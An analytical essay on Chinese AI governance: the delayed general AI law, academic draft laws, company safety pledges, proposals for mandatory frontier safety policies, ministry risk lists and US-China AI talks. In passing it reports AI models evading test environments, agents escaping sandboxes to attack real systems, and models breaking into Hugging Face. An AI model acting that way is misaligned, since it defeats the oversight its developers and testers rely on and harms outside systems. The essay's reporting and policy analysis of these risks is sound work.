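A general AI law could close several of these gaps at once, because it could cover research, set fines and give ministries the legal grounds they need. The State Council promised in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans to submit a draft to the legislature's Standing Committee. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China’s Strategy for Global AI Governance*, say that more pressing economic problems then took priority over the law.

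Officials have talked about it a great deal in 2026:

- **March.** The justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year.
- **May.** The State Council's plan for the year promised to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee's plan told the bodies concerned to get on with research and drafting, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026).
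- **July.** A spokesman for the NDRC, the economic planning agency, called for faster work on the law, as 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported.
- **August.** Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.
- **November.** Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said China would speed up a basic, comprehensive law, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin.

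The formal commitment to a general AI law is weaker than it was in 2023, despite the talk of speed. The earlier plans were to submit a draft, but the State Council now promises only to make progress, and the Standing Committee will schedule a debate "as circumstances allow". Three days after Wang spoke, the Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed a law against cross-border corruption and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A bill normally needs three such sessions, so a general AI law is unlikely before well into 2027.

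No official draft is publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell whether one contains duties on loss of control. The statements give few clues. Safety standards for the whole life of a system could include tests for dangerous capabilities before release, or could require little more than GB/T 45654 does today. The NDRC's spokesman called in July for stronger risk monitoring and for AI to stay under human direction, but the impacts he named were on the economy and jobs.

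### What the scholars' drafts would require

Scholars have meanwhile written their own draft laws. One group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023 and a second version in 2024. The first would have required providers to assess risks before and during deployment and manage them through a "safety risk management system". The second applies its strictest controls only to activities on a negative list and has a separate chapter on promoting AI. Its tiers of risk come from the European Union's AI Act, and some of its approach to liability comes from the Guangzhou Internet Court. Qiao-Franco and van Beek decline to predict the model law's effect, because earlier expert drafts in similar fields had very different outcomes.

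A newer draft comes from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, whose researchers cut it from 174 articles to 99 in about half a year. They visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with ministries, Red Star News reports in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The draft rates AI systems on how much they can do on their own, how reliable their judgment is, and how much harm their task could cause. Regulators would then look for mismatches, such as a task on which lives depend being run by a system that can act for hours without supervision but cannot recognise when something is wrong.

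Sun Xiaoxia, who leads the institute behind this idea, argues that risk does not come from how powerful the machine is. Most experts who warn of catastrophic AI risk believe that it does, at least for the most capable models. The disagreement matters if, for example, a company publishes the weights of a model that is very good at virology. At that point the model has no particular task, so there is no mismatch between model and task to assess. By the time someone downloads it and asks for help with a pathogen, no regulator can withdraw it. A threshold based on the model's capability would have applied before publication.

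The Zhejiang approach covers loss of control better. Its reliability test includes whether people can take over from the system and whether the system's behaviour stays within bounds, so a highly autonomous system that failed both would count as a mismatch. Sun concedes that the researchers still have to work out how to measure reliability and how large a gap is too large. The draft also bans some applications, whatever their task.

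The group has since focused on other issues. 财新's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces the first version of Zhejiang University's proposed AI law by describing disputes over copyright, wrong answers and deepfakes. It reports that the proposal also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance and too many procedures before release. The second version, published on 7 November, deals with agents, including questions such as who pays when an agent orders the wrong takeaway (杨, *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, 2026).

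The scholars who speak in the official press have similar priorities. Zhi wants regulation by sector first and a general law once conditions are ripe, and he emphasizes encouraging innovation. His list for the next three to five years covers data, liability, international cooperation and moving registration and assessment duties from departmental rules into higher-level law. That move would make it easier to add tests for catastrophic risk later, but his list does not include them. In the same interview, Dai Xin of Peking University speaks of safety limits that leave room for experiment, which China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) renders as "clear safety red lines". Neither version defines the limits. If the drafters take their ideas mainly from law professors, the law may barely reflect the computer scientists' warnings.

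Cities may pass AI laws before the national government does. Hangzhou published a draft regulation on its AI industry in August 2026, and the Zhejiang researchers worked on their national draft while also doing research for the city. *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (黄, 2026) describes a draft that mostly promotes the industry, with support for one-person companies and protection from liability over open-source data. The draft also contains a graded safety assessment for open-source AI. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the magazine 瞭望, presents local laws as early trials for future national rules on AI safety. If so, Hangzhou's assessment could influence those rules, but a city that competes for AI companies has little reason to make it strict.

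### What companies have promised and published

Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, were among the twenty that signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to publish how they would respond. They also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

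None of the three has published such a framework, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some foreign companies broke the promise too, since eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing by December 2025. Most of China's leading developers never signed.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 under an industry alliance that CAICT leads. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities promptly. The July 2025 version added a promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. Neither version, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, commits companies to a threshold or to withholding a dangerous model. There is also no known penalty for breaking the pledge.

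Only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations, according to a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues. The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which meant it as an example for companies to adopt. It calls for stronger protection and more oversight as a model approaches "yellow lines". If a model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to stop further development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire.

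Companies may do more than they publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capability without releasing the results. That report relies on an unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the company would have held a model back if the results had been bad. In October 2026, according to Caixin, ByteDance set up a separate large-model safety department to control the risks of agents.

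DeepSeek did not take part when companies renewed the pledge in July 2025, but it may be testing for more serious dangers than some of the companies that did. The list of signatories mostly shows which companies were willing to appear at the ceremony, so it is a poor guide to their safety practices.

### A proposal to make safety policies compulsory

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji universities and at two universities abroad, want regulators to go further, and propose that every frontier developer in China maintain a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, the developer names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, commits to regular tests and states in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

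For example, a developer might set its threshold at the point where a model can guide a student with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus. It would release models below that threshold as usual. If a test showed a new model getting close, the developer would have to apply the measures it had already listed, such as stricter filters, restricted access or a delayed release.

The proposal relies on existing procedures. It would add the policy to the documents a provider must keep under GB/T 45654, and add tests for catastrophic risk to the 31 existing ones. Developers might have to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests on each new frontier model and report the results. The CAC would approve a service only if the developer had done both. At a minimum, the policy would have to include several thresholds above the current model's abilities.

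That last condition would make the policy easy to adopt at first, because no model now on sale would need to change. The proposal also uses the leadership's vocabulary. Chinese law divides emergencies into four phases, and the proposal places the safety policy in the first two, prevention and early warning. It compares the policy to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes.

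The paper acknowledges that the policies cover only dangers that someone has thought of and can measure, and that they depend on companies to report honestly on themselves. Another problem is that the approval system applies only to public services, so it would not test a model that its developer used only internally.

California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow similar policies since January 2026, with fines of up to a million dollars, and New York will do so from 2027. A legal duty might be needed because companies can weaken policies they adopt voluntarily. Anthropic published the first such policy in 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

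The paper appeared in English at a conference in Montreal in June 2026. No Chinese regulator is known to have responded. Officials may have received a similar version in Chinese, which outsiders would not see.

### Do soft rules harden?

Some argue that Chinese pledges and standards are often early drafts of rules, and the record gives this some support. An industry alliance drafted a voluntary pledge on recommendation algorithms about two years before the CAC issued binding rules. The health ministry's 2002 laboratory standard came before the State Council's 2004 regulation, and the 2003 embryo principles came before a criminal offence. GB/T 45654 began as a technical document in February 2024 and became a national standard fourteen months later.

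Failures are just as easy to find and include most of the texts on catastrophic AI risk. The 2021 ethical norms asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times, but five years later no binding rule specifies how they must do so. The Seoul commitments led to no Chinese safety frameworks. The August 2026 report that a Moonshot model had evaded a British test environment is not known to have led to any new rule.

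The government had a motive for making earlier voluntary rules binding that it lacks for these texts. The CAC wanted control over what people see, so it had a reason to regulate algorithms. The rules on laboratories and embryos became binding after an accident or a scandal had embarrassed the government. A standard that stays voluntary for years without either motive will probably not become law, however official the body that wrote it.

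The history of GB/T 45654 should worry optimists most. While turning the document into a national standard, TC260 dropped the passage on long-term, catastrophic risks, and none of the 31 risks in the final version covers them.

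## What the government does when safety conflicts with growth and rivalry

AI safety and AI development can conflict, as when a safety test delays a popular model. The government's actions in such cases are better evidence of how much influence safety advice has than officials' statements, which usually say that the two aims support each other. In July 2026, for example, Xinhua repeated Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and added that keeping it controllable would not shackle it.

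### Targets for using AI

In 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", an initiative to spread AI through the economy. It aims to raise adoption of AI agents and intelligent devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Lee's essay for the American Special Competitive Studies Project, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). The current five-year plan also makes AI adoption one of its main strategies, and local governments offer AI companies funding and lower rents, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

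No known target for reducing catastrophic AI risk has numbers and dates comparable to those for AI adoption. This probably affects what officials ask of experts. In Guangdong's climate programmes, officials whose appraisals depended on targets wanted to know whether a measure would be finished on time and seldom discussed its substance. An official who has to show 70% adoption next year has a similar reason to dislike a test that delays AI agents.

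The targets are weaker evidence about frontier models because they reward using AI rather than making it more capable, and an agent that answers customers' complaints adds little to the risk of catastrophe. Wide use also causes ordinary accidents, such as deleted mailboxes, which can lead regulators to act.

### Open models and the off switch

The conflict is harder to resolve for open-weight models. They help Chinese companies win users abroad, and they are part of what China offers developing countries, according to Zhou Bo of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, quoted in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Restricting them would therefore harm China diplomatically as well as commercially.

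Developers also argue that open-weight models have safety benefits, because security teams can inspect them and adapt them for defence. The Straits Times reported that when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate because more restricted American models had been less useful. But anyone can modify a published model and redistribute it with little oversight.

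Zhou, who works at the centre Fu Ying leads, called for talks on AI dangers and praised China's emphasis on open source in the same interview. So this circle of experts will not necessarily advise officials to restrict open models.

Officials may also worry less about loss of control because they trust their own power to intervene. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report from Beijing, describes a hypothetical Chinese response to a rogue AI, which is to pull the plug, cut off the internet and detain those responsible. These steps might stop a system running in a Chinese data centre, but they would not stop a model whose weights people in fifty countries had already downloaded, so the policy on open weights undermines the remedy.

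### Control, speed and a third group

Lee argues that the main Chinese debate is between control and speed, whereas Americans debate safety against speed. The Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign espionage and domestic political security, and the CAC are on the side of control. The MIIT and the NDRC, both central to carrying out AI Plus, are on the side of speed. A smaller community, in which Lee places the science ministry, Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics, worries about frontier risks. Lee thinks this group has far less institutional authority than either of the other two.

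The rest of the evidence mostly supports this ranking. The CAC can withhold approval from a service and the MIIT runs industrial policy, while the science ministry's committee and the laboratory have written only guidance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no frontier AI evaluator with clear powers. It reports that the bodies with authority can't test models, and that expertise in testing often sits in bodies with little authority. It finds the same problem in Washington, so this alone does not show that China cares less about safety.

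The frontier-risk community also lacks allies elsewhere. Lee sees little sign in the armed forces' public doctrine that anyone is arguing for restraint. Political content is a more immediate worry for developers, because a violation can lose them business. Experts also cannot count on the kind of public anger that pushed the environment ministry to act on smog. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet public debate to state control rather than consent.

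Lee's division oversimplifies the CAC's role, as Lee partly concedes. The CAC belongs to the control camp, but it also supervises the committee that wrote the frameworks on loss of control. The CAC may be more receptive to experts who present an uncontrollable model as a threat to the party's control than to experts who ask for slower development, a request that would set them against the NDRC and the MIIT.

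### The security minister's six risks

On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in the CAC's magazine. Lee calls it an unusually comprehensive public account of AI risk from the security apparatus. The Chinese text sets out six categories.

| Chen's category | Main examples | Bearing on catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours | None |
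| Cyberattacks | American models that find software flaws in bulk and link attacks together | Close, if attackers disabled critical infrastructure |
| Espionage and leaks | Data mining by foreign spies; agents that outsiders can hijack | Little |
| Foreign dominance of technology | Entity lists and export controls | None |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, biased data and laws that lag behind | Little |
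| Warfare | Algorithms that help to choose targets and make decisions | Some, though Chen is concerned with who gains the advantage |

Neither loss of control nor biological weapons is among the six. Chen mentions OpenClaw, the agent that spread through Chinese offices early in the year, but the concern is that a person could take it over remotely. The passage on opaque algorithms is about bias and responsibility. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that the essay doesn't mention human extinction, although American laboratories had spent the previous week warning of it.

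According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen proposed a supervision platform with early warning, stronger security reviews, better coordination between departments and more research into China's own chips and software. Chen did not suggest slowing down, but did ask for faster progress on laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. Such laws could matter to experts on catastrophic risk, because the generative AI rules exempt research, but Chen wanted them mainly to protect against foreign enemies and political unrest.

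The list may reflect the concerns of Chen's ministry more than those of the leadership, since an intelligence service is bound to look for enemies. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, had presented a different list of five kinds of risk. The second was that sudden leaps in capability were bringing out a risk of extreme loss of control. 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang asked for high vigilance, referring to agents that had escaped test environments and attacked real systems outside. The fourth category included AI making it easier to enter sensitive work in biology and genetics.

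Wang's remarks are more encouraging for the experts than Chen's essay. Wang's bureau is apparently the one that Sheehan thinks drafted the generative AI rules, so it would be a natural choice to write a binding rule on dangerous capabilities. But Wang is several ranks below Chen, and was explaining risks to reporters rather than announcing a duty for developers.

### An American proposal to slow down

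In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the American laboratory Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", in which developers everywhere would advance their most capable models more slowly. He said this would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

Beijing had good reason to refuse the terms, since accepting them would have meant agreeing to stay behind in AI. According to The News International, Amodei also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and continued to support export controls on advanced chips. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, said China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause shaped by American companies.

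The nuclear test ban is a useful comparison. China accepted it in 1996, after its scientists had done most of the work a ban would have prevented and the other nuclear powers had stopped testing. Amodei's proposal met neither condition, though China has since come closer to meeting the first. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that in early October Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Leaders who believe that figure might be more willing to accept a mutual limit, or they might decide they can win.

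The American government did not want a limit either. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Before meeting Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way. It would be unfair to treat China's refusal as proof of indifference, because even a government that took the risk of extinction seriously might not slow down when its main rival had also refused.

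The News International quotes the researcher Gabriel Wagner, who sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The texts support his view, since TC260 published framework 3.0, with its passages on deceptive and self-improving models, in the same month. But publishing a voluntary framework required almost no sacrifice from China, while a slowdown would have required a large one. Neither decision shows whether the government would accept a moderate loss of growth for the sake of safety.

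Washington's policy shows there are choices in between. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers of the most capable models for up to 30 days' access before release, so that security agencies can test for advanced hacking ability. The scheme is voluntary and contested, according to Asia Society, but the administration adopted it despite rejecting a slowdown. Beijing could likewise reject Amodei's terms and still examine its own companies' models.

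### What the two governments wrote down

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024, but they have published few commitments.

| Meeting | Published result | Part of outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No concrete understanding | Diplomats and security officials led both sides |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not public |
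| Beijing, May 2026 | China announced a new dialogue on AI | Not public |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | One sentence saying that trade negotiators had discussed AI | None named |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Public proposals, but no known role in the talks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A short Chinese record of the leaders' meeting | None named |

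The September agreement is the most concrete of the recent results. The two governments published almost the same two commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Americans called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither text defined an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or limited what developers could do.

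Officials said more about the Shenzhen meeting than they put in writing. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted people to stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese government published only a brief account of the meeting, which adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place as a separate meeting.

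### Did advisers bring about the talks?

The best candidates for influence are scholars at Tsinghua's security centre, CISS. The centre had published an argument that AI safety should be an important topic in high-level talks with the United States. On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, China Daily quoted two of the centre's researchers. Sun Chenghao suggested that each government name the responsible departments, settle which incidents required notification and arrange regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Zhou wanted a crisis mechanism with clear conditions for making contact.

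Two days later the governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The scholars' advice came first, but that is only weak evidence of influence, because AI had been on the official agenda since May and the trade negotiators had discussed it on 20 September. Officials had probably settled most of the text by the time the article appeared, and a state newspaper may have sought out scholars who would welcome it. The wording is also evidence against their influence, because the announcement omits the distinctive parts of their advice, which were the conditions for making contact and the regular place for technical experts.

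The influence of unofficial meetings is harder to judge. Beijing Review's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists among its related coverage the third round of a "Track 1.5" dialogue with the United States, which Beijing hosted in August. Such meetings let officials and outside experts try out ideas without committing anyone to them. A negotiator could pick up an idea from these meetings, or from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, without any public record of it. But no negotiator is known to have credited either, and both governments had their own reasons to want a way of calling each other in an emergency.

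The officials in charge were not AI specialists. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, in talks that were mainly about trade. China had sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania to the earlier talks in Geneva. Asia Society blames the collapse of the Geneva channel mainly on the lack of people with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models, though the change of American government in 2025 would have threatened it anyway.

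Experts may have more to do once officials need them to run the channel. Asia Society expects a lasting arrangement to take one to two years, perhaps including exchanges between testing bodies that start with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. CnAISDA, which already represents China in talks with foreign institutes, could take part. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Sheehan suggested that the two countries could compare methods of testing for loss of control and building secure test environments, and that they could do so without accepting binding limits.

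Kyle Chan of Brookings said at the same event that an official dialogue matters because it gives a "green light from the top in China". This implies that the leadership's permission comes before much of the experts' work. The experts' conversations with Americans can then improve the tests, but they are poor evidence that the experts persuaded the leadership to allow them.

### Choices that would tell more

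If regulators delayed a domestic release on safety grounds, that would be much stronger evidence than anything agreed in Washington or Shenzhen, because they would be accepting a definite loss for a Chinese company in order to prevent a harm that might never happen. Requiring a developer to keep a model's weights private, or giving Shanghai AI Laboratory a right to test competitors' models before release, would be similar.

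There is no public case of any of these. The closest measure is the restriction on OpenClaw, but it applied only to users in state bodies. Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, looks more like the opposite case. Its July release seemed to be coordinated with Xi's appearance at the Shanghai conference, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The model later evaded a British test environment, and no Chinese regulator is known to have restricted it after that finding.

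The state can stop a product when it wants to, as it did with the Toutiao news app in 2018 and with genetically modified rice for more than a decade. A lack of power therefore probably does not explain why it has not stopped a frontier model. Regulators may not have seen a Chinese model they considered dangerous enough to stop, and few companies publish the test results that would show whether any model is that dangerous.

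Chinese regulators may also have quietly delayed a model release. If a company announced a model for May and released it in August, the cause could be a failed safety test, a chip shortage or trouble with political content, and the CAC would not have to disclose which. Safety would be the more likely reason if the company also published a worrying test result, or if it offered the model only through its own service after years of releasing weights.

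Such decisions may become harder to avoid. In December, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow. The AI Plus deadline of 2027 is about a year away, so officials may have to decide what to do about a dangerous model while trying to get far more people to use agents.
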